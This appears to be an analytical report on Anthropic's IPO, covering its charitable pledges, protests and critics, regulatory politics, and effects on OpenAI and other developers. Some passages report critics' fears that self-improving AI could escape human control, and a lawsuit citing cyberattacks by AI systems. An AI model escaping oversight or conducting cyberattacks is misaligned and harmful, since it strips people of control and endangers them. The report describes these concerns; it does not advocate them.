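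TechCrunch's figures imply an average match of 2.3 shares for each one pledged. If the estimate is right, about two-thirds of the pledged shares qualify for the three-to-one match. Employees have pledged about 8% of their shares and options, a much smaller proportion than the founders have, but donations that the company matches are more likely to happen.

The matches also explain the $2.0 billion charge that helped turn Anthropic's second-quarter operating profit into a third-quarter loss. The charge rises with the share price, so Anthropic's promise has become more expensive as the company has done better. At the May price of about $58, the charge would cover roughly 34 million shares, which would have cost $340 million at $10 each.

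Weinberg pointed out this cost before the IPO in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*. Most of it may still be to come. If Anthropic has not yet recorded the other 524 million or so matching shares, they would add about $43 billion of charges at $83 a share, more than the company's revenue over the past four quarters. The charges would be smaller if Anthropic recorded many of the matches in earlier years, when its shares were worth less. Shareholders would bear the cost through dilution of about 3%, not through a shortage of cash.

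### What charities can expect

Canelakes compared TechCrunch's estimate, which leaves out the founders, with the $617 billion that Americans gave to charity in 2025. At the share price on 23 November, the estimate came to $144 billion, nearly a quarter of that total. But Anthropic's donors won't give everything away in one year. If they gave away 5% of the full $250 billion each year, charities would receive about $12.5 billion, or 2% of what Americans already give.

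That would be a very large sum for causes with few donors. Coefficient Giving, the funder set up by Cari Tuna and her husband, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, has directed just over $8 billion since 2014 to global health, animal welfare, AI safety and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good. Many of Anthropic's founders and staff have close ties to the movement, according to AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026), so these causes will probably get far more than their usual share.

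If a twentieth of the $12.5 billion went to AI safety, the field would receive about $625 million a year. That is close to what Coefficient Giving has averaged across all its causes. AI safety organisations may struggle to spend that much well, because experienced researchers are scarce and Anthropic and its rivals pay them very high salaries. Some of the money would raise wages or support weaker projects.

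Global health charities can absorb more money, since they can buy more vaccines or mosquito nets without first training specialists. In July Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to the charity evaluator GiveWell to $1 billion. The philosopher Peter Singer told the Associated Press that the new wealth was a "once-in-a-lifetime kind of opportunity" to reduce extreme poverty. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May that the leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving, though donors may give less than they intend.

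The lock-up will delay most employees' gifts until spring 2027, and some of the money may then stay in donor-advised funds, which don't have to pay out anything in a given year. Adam Nash runs Daffy, which provides such funds and works with Anthropic. He expects younger donors to give faster because they can see what AI is already doing. He has a business interest in saying so, but the argument makes sense for AI safety, because a donor who thinks the dangerous period will come within a few years has little reason to save money for 2040.

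Charities that hire staff before the money arrives risk a shortfall if Anthropic's share price falls. Effective altruist groups faced a similar problem in 2022. The FTX Future Fund had committed about $160 million in grants by September, and when FTX collapsed that November, many recipients never got what they had been promised. Anthropic has real customers and far more cash than FTX did, but its share price has already swung widely.

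### Control, tax and independence

Critics of large-scale philanthropy often complain that donors get credit for giving away money they still control. Fortune reported, for example, that Elon Musk's foundation gave most of its 2025 donations to another Musk nonprofit. Critics could make the same complaint about Anthropic's fund as long as Anthropic owns it and can decide everything it does.

Some of the company's other giving also helps its business. Anthropic has pledged $150 million to Claude Corps, which pays early-career workers to help nonprofits use AI. At least 400 host organisations will get a $10,000 grant and free Claude credits, and some may later become paying customers. Daniela Amodei told Fortune (2026) that she hoped others would copy and improve the programme, and said philanthropy was part of how the founders thought the company should be run. This is a fair defence of helping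 charities with a product they want, but a weaker defence of keeping the fund's rules open, because Anthropic could pay workers directly or give to nonprofits under rules that also stopped it from taking the money back.

The tax complaint applies more to the founders' pledge than to the fund. Anthropic gets no deduction for moving shares into a company it owns. A founder who sold $1 billion of shares would owe about $370 million in tax and keep $630 million. If she gave the shares to a charity, the charity could receive the whole $1 billion and the government would get nothing. If the founders gave the full $112 billion they pledged, the government would collect about $41 billion less than if they sold the same shares. Taxpayers therefore help to fund the gifts without choosing the causes. A founder who gave her shares away would still be much poorer than if she had sold them, even if she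 also deducted the gift from her taxable income. If she kept the shares, the government would collect no tax on her gains for now.

A harder problem is that some of the people who judge Anthropic may come to depend on its money. An organisation that tests Claude for dangerous behaviour could get most of its budget from Anthropic's staff. Even without any threats, its researchers could see that publishing an alarming result might lower the share price and leave their donors with less to give.

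Anthropic already funds some of the public debate about its industry. It has given $40 million this year to Public First Action, a bipartisan group that campaigns for AI safeguards. The group may hold the same views whoever funds it, but it would need some courage to campaign for a rule that hurt Anthropic and helped its rivals.

Defenders can point out that the donors are thousands of separate employees, some of whom are harsh critics of the company. AI safety groups also have few other sources of money on this scale. Donors can reduce the problem by selling the shares early and letting independent committees choose the grants. Tuna and Moskovitz, who invested early in Anthropic, moved their stake to a nonprofit last year so that they wouldn't profit personally. But this doesn't remove the dependence, because the nonprofit will still have more to give if Anthropic's shares rise. Groups that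 evaluate Anthropic's models would be safer with a limit on how much of their budget comes from the company and its staff.

Others object to a few rich people deciding matters that affect everyone. The Trump White House has attacked effective altruism for its interest in animal welfare and in comparing the value of different lives. Olson reported that Taylor Budowich, a former White House official, singled out a 2010 blog post in which Dario Amodei called an adult's death "perhaps 2 or 3 times worse than an infant's death". Anyone dividing a health budget between children and adults has to make a similar choice, and Amodei at least made his openly, though the comparison sounds cold.

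The objection is stronger for aid to workers who lose their jobs to AI. Governments usually decide who gets unemployment support, and voters can remove them if they decide badly. If Anthropic's fund pays some of these workers directly, the company will choose whom to compensate for harm that its own products may have caused. The fund could act faster than Congress, and people who need the money may not care where it comes from. But a worker the fund turned down could not appeal to anyone outside Anthropic unless the company set up an independent review.

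## Protests and criticism of Anthropic's power

Several dozen people protested outside the Nasdaq building in New York on 19 November while Anthropic's executives rang the opening bell inside. More than 100 gathered at the company's San Francisco headquarters the same day, and police arrested about eight people in the two cities. Other critics made some of the same complaints in a statement with more than 1,000 signatures and in a lawsuit against five AI developers.

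### The protests

| Date and place | Groups | Turnout | Main demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November, lobby of Anthropic's New York office | Climate Defenders, New York Communities for Change, Planet Over Profit | Two to three dozen | Stop the IPO |
| 19 November, Nasdaq, New York | Stop Funding Billionaires, Sunrise NYC, ACT UP and others | Several dozen | Freeze AI development and don't bail out the industry |
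| 19 November, Anthropic's headquarters, San Francisco | Stop AI and others | Over 100 | Ban recursive self-improvement |

The turnout in the lobby comes from *Activists take over the Anthropic lobby in NYC* (Pak, 2026). Police arrested four people who sat down at the entrance during the Nasdaq protest, according to *Protestors against Anthropic IPO arrested after rally in Times Square* (Pak, 2026).

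The New York protesters talked mostly about money, health care, the climate and war. Hendrix (2026) reported in *No Bailout for the AI Bubble, Anthropic IPO Protesters Say* that James Inniss of New York Communities for Change said Anthropic threatened people "pension fund-style", because AI was a worse bubble than American housing in 2008. Stop Funding Billionaires argued that insiders could sell their shares while retirement savings in index funds took the losses, according to *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic’s IPO* (Wilkins, 2026).

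Anthropic accounts for only a small part of the danger to savers. Based on analysts' estimates of how much Anthropic stock Nasdaq-100 funds will buy, someone with $10,000 in such a fund would own roughly $60 to $150 of Anthropic and lose $30 to $75 if its price halved. That saver would lose far more in an industry-wide crash, mostly through Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies the fund already owned.

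Some speakers also blamed Anthropic for deaths in the American war against Iran, including those of children at a bombed school. Wilkins reports that the US military used Claude in the war, but not that Claude chose the school as a target. The limits that led to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon still allow much military work.

In San Francisco, the protesters' main fear was losing control of AI. Dozens of people sat or stood in Anthropic's doorway from about noon, and police made arrests at around 2:30pm, according to Focal News' *Four Arrested as Anti-AI Protesters Block Anthropic Headquarters on IPO Day* (2026). Pho (2026) reported in *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* that one of the four people arrested was Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of Stop AI. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, also took part in the protest.

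Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Palisade Research, argued that governments should ban companies from developing technology that they themselves say could endanger everyone's lives. Anthropic's prospectus makes this argument hard to dismiss. But Anthropic says that it has not developed recursive self-improvement and that the technology may never arrive, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Draws San Francisco Protest Over Human Control of AI* (2026). Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code while people choose the goals, so lawmakers drafting a ban would also have to decide how much of the remaining work Claude may do.

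### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signers say Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". They accuse it of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for "self-serving regulation". They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and call on people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power".

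The signers rarely agree about AI. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. The psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel-winning economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben also signed. There were more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

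Such a broad list of signers is good evidence that distrust of Anthropic goes well beyond one camp. It is weaker evidence for any particular charge, because the wording lets people sign for opposite reasons. People who think Anthropic wants too many rules and people who think it wants too few can both object to "self-serving regulation". A Fields Medal in mathematics also doesn't give a signer special knowledge of Anthropic's safety work. A few signers have a commercial interest. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which Anthropic treated as a rival when it hired its banks, and Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, has advised Elon Musk's xAI.

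The charge that Anthropic is racing is well supported. The Center for AI Safety says that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement while presenting it to investors as a core advantage (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic*). Mowshowitz drew much the same conclusion from the prospectus. Anthropic did drop its commitment to pause, but the charge that it did so "quietly" is unfair because it published the new policy. Its decision to delay pretraining of its next model counts slightly in its favour, but Amodei announced the delay after the MisAnthropic Statement appeared.

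Anthropic had answered a similar accusation in September, when Coxon resigned. A spokesperson said the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Anthropic pointed to its tests for dangerous abilities in biology and cybersecurity.

This reply compares Anthropic with its rivals, but the signers' complaint doesn't depend on any comparison, because the safest company in a dangerous industry can still be dangerous. Outsiders could settle much of the comparison by testing every developer's models in the same way. But most of the signers' anger is about how much risk a company may impose on people who never agreed to it, which test results can't settle.

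### The lawsuit to stop frontier development

On 12 November four nonprofits asked the San Francisco Superior Court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new AI models. The plaintiffs are the consumer group Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. They cite executives' own warnings and cyberattacks by AI systems. In their complaint, they argue that no other industry may treat unsafe products, "much less ones that could kill us all", as inevitable (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

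The nonprofits are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The law also covers disputes between parties that aren't competitors. Under it, a court can order a company to stop a practice or return money, but can't award damages. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the complaint lists five practices as unlawful, including recursive self-improvement and developing superintelligence.

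The plaintiffs first have to show that these practices cost them money or property. The California Supreme Court made this easier for campaign groups in 2023, when it ruled that an organisation can count staff time it diverted to fight a practice that threatens its mission. It will be harder to show that the companies are breaking an existing law, or to persuade a judge that the work is unfair, because Congress hasn't banned building superintelligence. California judges can also refuse cases that would require them to decide complex policy questions better left to lawmakers.

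Anthropic's prospectus helps the plaintiffs show that the danger is serious, but a warning that a product could one day cause a catastrophe is not an admission that making it is illegal now. By 13 November, no court had ruled and no defendant had filed a response. Defendants in California usually have 30 days to respond after receiving the complaint, so the first responses may not come until mid-December.

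The plaintiffs will probably struggle to win an order this broad. If they won one, it would weaken Anthropic's main reason for not stopping alone, because its largest American rivals would have to stop at the same time, though Chinese developers would not. Even a partial success could matter, since the plaintiffs would be able to demand internal documents about the models if the case survives the first challenges.

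### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when the people who make or enforce rules come to serve the industry they oversee instead of the public. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that companies often want regulation because it can keep competitors out. Suppose a large bakery chain campaigns for a safety inspection that costs every bakery $500 a year. The inspection may make bread safer, but some corner bakeries close because of the cost, and the chain, which can easily afford it, gets their customers.

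David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state laws that he said were hurting startups, according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. LinkedIn's co-founder Reid Hoffman defended Anthropic as "one of the good guys". Neither was neutral, since Sacks was a venture capitalist who invested in technology startups and Hoffman was a director of Microsoft, which agreed to invest in Anthropic a month later.

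Critics claim that Anthropic backs rules that cost smaller rivals more, and that it gains influence over the people who write those rules.

**Anthropic backs rules.** This is true, although it has also tried to soften some of them.

| Proposal | Whom it covered | What Anthropic did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | Developers of models that cost over $100 million to train | Asked for changes, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs | The governor vetoed it |
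| Ten-year ban on state AI laws, 2025 | All AI developers | Opposed it | The Senate rejected it, 99 to 1 |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Mainly developers with yearly revenue above $500 million | Supported it | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 | Mainly developers with yearly revenue above $500 million | Welcomed it after the governor signed it | Law |

Anthropic's support for safety laws can't show whether its fear of AI is sincere, because a company that wanted to burden its rivals would back them too.

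The claim that the rules cost smaller rivals more is mostly wrong for startups, because SB 53's thresholds exempt them from its main duties. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, Amodei (2025) replied to critics that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. That is a good answer for startups that build products on Claude, but it doesn't cover those that want to train a competing model. Those startups would still be exempt until they had grown quite large.

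The claim fits medium-sized developers better. If complying with a law cost every covered company $10 million a year, a developer with $500 million in annual revenue would spend 2% of it. Anthropic, whose third-quarter revenue was running at $68 billion a year, would spend about 0.015%. The law could also hurt startups indirectly if it led a larger company to stop releasing open models.

**Anthropic gains influence over lawmakers.** Anthropic is certainly trying to influence lawmakers. In the autumn of 2026, the press obtained a draft federal AI safety bill that the company had shared with a few congressional offices. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, said policymakers had wanted to see what the company's proposals would look like as a bill. Companies often send lawmakers draft text, but whoever writes the first version strongly influences what others debate.

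Anthropic's political spending is large but not unusual for the industry. It reported a little over $3 million of federal lobbying in 2025, roughly an eighth of Meta's total. Its $40 million for Public First Action is about a third of the $125 million raised in 2025 by Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state AI laws. Leading the Future's donors included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

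The dispute with the Pentagon suggests that Anthropic has had little success influencing the federal government so far, since a company that had captured its regulators would expect better treatment. Congress also hasn't created an AI regulator that Anthropic could capture. Anthropic's influence may grow now that Democrats, who stress the need to regulate AI, have won back control of Congress.

### Whether the rules are too weak

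Some critics who want stricter regulation accuse Anthropic of supporting rules that place almost no burden on it. This charge fits the evidence better than Sacks's. SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, and Anthropic already had one. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter. Developers may also rewrite their frameworks if they publish the changes and their reasons. In February 2026, a month after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause.

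Constantin reported that the Center for AI Safety says Anthropic has lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. The clearest example is SB 1047, a California bill that the center's political arm co-sponsored. Anthropic asked lawmakers to limit the state's power to penalise developers before any harm had happened, and they largely agreed. The two organisations had therefore disagreed about regulation long before the IPO.

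The leaked federal draft drew similar criticism. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) objected that Anthropic had opened with a compromise instead of asking for what it wanted, and that the terms were also bad. Cimino said the draft left out some newer ideas, such as those in Amodei's essay on pacing AI development, because Anthropic was still working out whether they could become law. A legal limit on the pace of development could cost Anthropic a great deal, so supporting one in a bill would be much better evidence of its sincerity than publishing an essay.

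Anthropic's best defence is that a modest law is better than none. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 even after lawmakers had softened it, and he signed SB 53 a year later. Disclosure rules also make it harder for a less careful developer to keep its safety practices secret.

Anthropic voluntarily gave up some revenue in 2025 when it stopped selling Claude to companies under Chinese control. Amodei said the decision cost it significant short-term revenue. Anthropic's support for limits on selling advanced chips to China is weaker evidence of sacrifice, because those limits mainly hurt its Chinese competitors and Nvidia.

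More evidence could settle much of this dispute. The charge will look much weaker if Anthropic lobbies for large fines and outside inspections in 2027, and stronger if it helps Congress replace state laws with a milder national one. People would still disagree about whether a company should help write its own rules at all. Few outsiders know the technology as well as its developers, but the developers also have the most to gain from lenient rules.

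### Too much power, whatever the intentions

Other critics object to how much power Anthropic has, even if its leaders mean well. In his January essay, Amodei himself named AI companies among those that could use powerful AI to seize control.

The worry about technology is that the first company to automate AI research could improve its models so fast that nobody would catch up. For now, Anthropic's rivals are close behind it or ahead, and competition probably slowed its growth in the third quarter. This is good evidence that Anthropic is not a monopoly today, but weaker evidence against a future in which a small lead helps a company extend it further. It may be too late to act by the time anyone knows whether that can happen, so people have to decide how much risk to accept, and they can disagree about that even if they agree on the odds.

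Customers can also come to depend on Claude. In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of the direct access that Windsurf, a maker of programming tools, had to its models, with less than a week's notice. Press reports had named OpenAI as a likely buyer of Windsurf, and Anthropic didn't want to supply a competitor. The case supports both sides, since Anthropic could disrupt Windsurf within days, but Windsurf stayed in business by offering its users other companies' models almost as quickly. Leaving may become harder as companies let Claude do work that their own staff no longer know how to do. Researchers could measure this by tracking how long large customers take to switch.

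The IPO probably adds most to Anthropic's political power, because it lets founders and employees turn their shares into cash. Their holdings were worth about $374 billion at the offer price. One percent of that would pay for almost a quarter of the roughly $16 billion that candidates, parties and outside groups spent on the 2024 federal elections. Elon Musk spent around $290 million on those elections, and each Anthropic founder received nearly that much before tax from the shares sold in the offering.

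Defenders can reply that Anthropic has barred its Public Benefit Fund from using its shares for political donations, and that thousands of employees won't all support the same candidates. Rival AI donors also spend heavily against the policies Anthropic supports. But having rich donors on both sides doesn't give more influence to people with no money to spend. American law allows individuals to spend unlimited sums on independent campaigning. People have long argued about whether a democracy should allow this, and Anthropic's good intentions don't help resolve that argument.

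The strongest general defence of Anthropic's power is that somebody will have it, and that OpenAI, Google or Musk would use it less carefully. This is a reason to prefer Anthropic to its rivals, but not to leave any of them without outside control. Many critics would rather give that control to governments, but the Pentagon wanted fewer limits on Claude than Anthropic did, which is a difficulty for their position.

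## Effects on OpenAI and other AI developers

OpenAI filed for its own IPO a week after Anthropic but has since postponed it until 2027. In the meantime, it has struggled to raise money privately while investors compare its losses with Anthropic's accounts. The effects on Google, Amazon and SpaceX are more mixed, because all three compete with Anthropic and also profit from it.

### OpenAI's changing plans

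At the start of 2026, OpenAI was preparing to list in the fourth quarter, and its executives worried that Anthropic would list first, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI planning IPO for late 2026, fears Anthropic might go public first*. On 8 June, OpenAI announced that it had sent the SEC a confidential draft, saying it expected the news to leak. It said a listing "may be a while" because some of its plans would be easier to carry out while it was private (Fox Business' *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*).

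That month Sam Altman told staff to expect a listing "within the next year", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI CEO Tells Staff to Expect IPO ‘Within the Next Year’* (2026). By the end of June, OpenAI was considering a delay to 2027 to seek a valuation of $1 trillion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*). In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told employees not to worry about Anthropic's timing because OpenAI was "running its own race" (Kanchwala, 2026, *OpenAI CFO Sarah Frier Tells Employees Not To Worry About Anthropic's IPO*).

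In September, Altman ruled out listing OpenAI in 2026, calling it an "ill-advised moment" given the work still needed on safety (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). Safety may be part of the reason, but OpenAI was already considering the delay in June because of its valuation. It also kept raising private money to build stronger models.

On 18 November, the day Anthropic set its IPO price, Altman said he didn't know whether Anthropic's approach to AI was safe and that the race needed more caution (Katz, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*). He repeated that OpenAI would go public at some point but gave no date (东方财富网, 2026, *Anthropic上市前夕 奥特曼重申OpenAI上市计划 此前曾因安全考量暂缓*). Two weeks later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was aiming to go public in the first half of 2027 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20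 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*).

An OpenAI offering soon after Anthropic publishes its 2026 results could be awkwardly timed, because OpenAI would be looking for buyers while many of Anthropic's shareholders were free to sell for the first time. About 1.7 billion Anthropic shares come out of lock-up after those results, worth more than $200 billion at the 3 December price. Any bankers who accepted Anthropic's six-month ban on working for rivals also couldn't join OpenAI's deal until about 20 May.

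### The two companies' accounts

| | OpenAI, April to June | Anthropic, April to June | OpenAI, July to September | Anthropic, July to September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $6.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $10.0 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | 18% | 144% | Almost 50% | 47% |
| Adjusted operating result | Loss of $10.1 billion | Profit of about $2.2 billion | Loss of $10.9 billion | Profit of about $2.5 billion |
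| Adjusted operating margin | −150% | 19% | −109% | 15% |

OpenAI's figures come from press reports collected by Dina (2026) in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. They are less reliable than Anthropic's, because OpenAI gave them to investors privately and hasn't published a prospectus that buyers could sue over.

OpenAI's adjusted loss leaves out $2.6 billion of stock-based pay, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Including it brings the third-quarter loss to $13.5 billion, compared with $567 million at Anthropic. Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026) describes OpenAI's loss as nearly 24 times higher. That is correct but not very informative, because Anthropic was so close to breaking even that a small change in its costs would have doubled or halved the ratio. Loss per dollar of revenue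 is a more useful measure, and it was $1.35 at OpenAI and 3 cents at Anthropic.

Anthropic's revenue lead over OpenAI is somewhat smaller than it looks, because OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, excludes the share of sales that cloud companies keep. If that share were a fifth, for example, Anthropic's third-quarter revenue would fall to about $15.5 billion under OpenAI's method, which is still about one and a half times OpenAI's.

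OpenAI was catching up by the end of the quarter. Its annualized revenue rose by more than 70% in three months, to roughly $50 billion in September, helped by new models and large price cuts. OpenAI expects revenue of $35 billion in 2026, which it can reach without growing beyond its September pace. It expects three times as much in 2027, $105 billion. Goldman Sachs forecasts that Anthropic's revenue will grow 2.6-fold in 2027, to $136 billion.

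OpenAI has also promised to spend more than Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported in January that OpenAI had committed to $1.4 trillion of data centre spending by 2033, which is 35 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Anthropic's $900.9 billion in commitments is 13 times its own. The comparison is rough because the OpenAI figure is ten months older and OpenAI may have changed its plans since.

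### A price for investors to compare

OpenAI's last completed funding round, in March, valued the company at $852 billion. In September, OpenAI sought to raise $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion or more, then lowered its target valuation to $1.25 trillion.

Investors can check that figure against Anthropic's share price. The offer price valued Anthropic at 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. At the same multiple, OpenAI would be worth about $880 billion, hardly more than in March. The Financial Times reported on 1 December that Anthropic's value of $1.5 trillion, rather than the $2 trillion first expected, had made OpenAI's price harder to defend. But Anthropic's shares closed that day at about $111, which put its fully diluted value at $2.0 trillion. Two days later, Anthropic's multiple was 32, which would make OpenAI worth almost $1.3 trillion.

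A high price for Anthropic can help OpenAI, and a low one can hurt it. Investors still have to decide how much to deduct for OpenAI's losses. Two investors told the Financial Times that OpenAI might have to list at a valuation below $1.25 trillion unless the mood towards AI improved.

### Costs, margins and shares as payment

OpenAI can now see Anthropic's accounts, the interest rates on its financing and how much it depends on its largest customers, while OpenAI's own draft filing remains confidential. A rival could use this information to decide how far to cut prices, but there is no good evidence yet that any has. OpenAI cut prices in the third quarter, before Anthropic published its accounts, so the prospectus can't have caused those cuts. So far, investors have used the information more than rivals have, by asking why OpenAI loses so much more money than Anthropic.

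Listed shares are also easier to use for acquisitions. Private companies can pay in shares too, as OpenAI did in 2025 when it bought the designer Jony Ive's device company for about $6.5 billion, mostly in its own shares. But a seller who accepts private shares has to trust a private valuation and may wait years to turn them into cash. It is still only a prediction that Anthropic will use its shares to buy other companies.

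The same difference could affect hiring. An engineer with similar offers from both companies may prefer Anthropic's shares because she can check their price every day and sell them on the exchange after any lock-up or waiting period. OpenAI would then have to offer her more. In the third quarter, before the listing, OpenAI already recorded more than twice as much stock-based pay as Anthropic. Anthropic's newly rich employees might also leave to start competitors, which would help the rest of the industry.

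### Whether Anthropic took OpenAI's investors

In October, OpenAI was hurrying to get funding commitments before Anthropic's IPO because the two companies were approaching similar investors, according to a Reuters report cited in 金融界's *OpenAI加速融资300亿美元，力争抢在Anthropic IPO前锁定资金* (2026). OpenAI met large funds the same week Anthropic held its investor day.

OpenAI's hurried fundraising fell short of its $30 billion target. Some investors reduced their commitments at the deadline on 30 October, and OpenAI lowered its target to at most $20 billion, according to *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026). It had received about $11 billion by 6 November, and reports on 1 December gave the same total. OpenAI has now given investors more time. One financial adviser told the Financial Times that none of their wealthy clients was interested.

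Anthropic probably made OpenAI's round harder mostly by giving investors an alternative they preferred. The timing also fits the idea that Anthropic used up the available money, but other evidence doesn't. More than half of the institutions that took part in Anthropic's offering received no shares, so many large investors still had money they had been willing to put into AI. Some of them could have filled OpenAI's $9 billion gap, but they may have objected to the price or the losses, or wanted shares they could sell at any time. AI stocks also fell sharply on the day of OpenAI's deadline, almost three weeks before Anthropic sold any shares to the public.

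### Google, Amazon and SpaceX

Google and Amazon have gained so much from their stakes in Anthropic that they benefit from its success even when it hurts their own AI products. At Anthropic's share price on 3 December, Google's stake was worth about $214 billion. Google bought part of that stake as recently as November, although Claude competes directly with Google's Gemini models.

Google owns about 13% of Anthropic but would still prefer customers to choose Gemini. If $1 of yearly profit moves from Gemini to Claude, Google loses the dollar and gains a claim on 13 cents. It gets more back if Anthropic runs the extra work on Google's chips. Amazon has less to lose because its own models are much less popular than Gemini. It also diversified in early 2026 by promising to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI.

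SpaceX competes with Anthropic by developing the Grok models, but it also rents computers to Anthropic under contracts worth up to $3.1 billion a month. A full year at that rate would bring in about $37 billion, half of what SpaceX raised in the main part of its record IPO. Anthropic's cash makes it a safer customer, and its rent can help pay for Grok. From early 2027, SpaceX can take the computers back on 90 days' notice, so Elon Musk will have to decide whether using them for Grok is worth more than the rent Anthropic is willing to pay.

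### Chinese and smaller developers

Two Chinese developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Each raised well under $1 billion, less than a hundredth of what Anthropic raised in November. American limits on chip exports may be a bigger obstacle for Chinese developers than this funding gap, because more money would not let them buy restricted chips. Their open models are cheaper than Anthropic's, so they could benefit if Anthropic raises its prices to please shareholders, though it has recently been cutting them.

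Kyle Stanford, an analyst at PitchBook, suggested that the share sales of SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI could either open the market to other companies or take up all the available money, according to Morningstar's *OpenAI joins the mega-AI lab IPO race, but timing is uncertain*. Both are still predictions. Anthropic's rise since late November should make investors more willing to look at smaller AI companies, but a developer with a few hundred million dollars of revenue will find it harder to interest a fund that can buy Anthropic on the exchange.

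### Whether the money speeds up the race

Anthropic kept about $117 billion from its share sales. OpenAI's operating costs in the third quarter, including stock-based pay, were about $23.5 billion. At that rate, Anthropic's proceeds would cover about 15 months of OpenAI's spending. The largest companies spend even more. In February, Amazon forecast about $200 billion of capital spending for 2026, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, forecast $175 billion to $185 billion. Not all of that is for AI, and both companies can pay for much of it from their other businesses.

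The listing arguably changed little because capital was already plentiful. OpenAI's March round brought in $122 billion of commitments, slightly more than Anthropic's public and private sales in November combined. Anthropic had $131 billion before it sold shares to the public, and it had already signed the contracts for its next computers. Developers also need chips, power and finished buildings, which more money can't produce quickly. In the short run, some of the extra money may only push up rents.

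Private money was much harder to raise in the autumn than in March. OpenAI had difficulty raising $20 billion in the same weeks that Anthropic sold $93.5 billion of shares to the public. If those conditions last, a listed developer will be able to keep expanding when a private one has to slow down. Anthropic will also pay part of what it raised to Google, Amazon and SpaceX for computing, and they can use the profits to develop competing models.

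Events in 2026 only partly support the argument that one listing forces others to follow. OpenAI announced its draft filing a week after Anthropic's and later rushed its private funding round because of Anthropic's IPO, but it delayed its own listing. Anthropic's lead in revenue, new models and lower prices probably put more pressure on OpenAI than its listing did.

OpenAI's customers may end up paying for most of the acceleration in its spending. The company could burn $45 billion of cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, according to estimates from The Information cited by Radar Digital. Adding OpenAI's revenue forecasts puts its total spending at roughly $80 billion in 2026 and $145 billion in 2027. It would therefore spend about 80% more while using slightly less of its investors' money. If its sales fall short, it will have to raise much more or slow down, and a successful Anthropic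 IPO would make slowing down less likely. Raising around $40 billion in 2027 would roughly cover the cash OpenAI expects to burn that year. Trying to raise an amount closer to Anthropic's would suggest that it wanted to match its rival's spending power.
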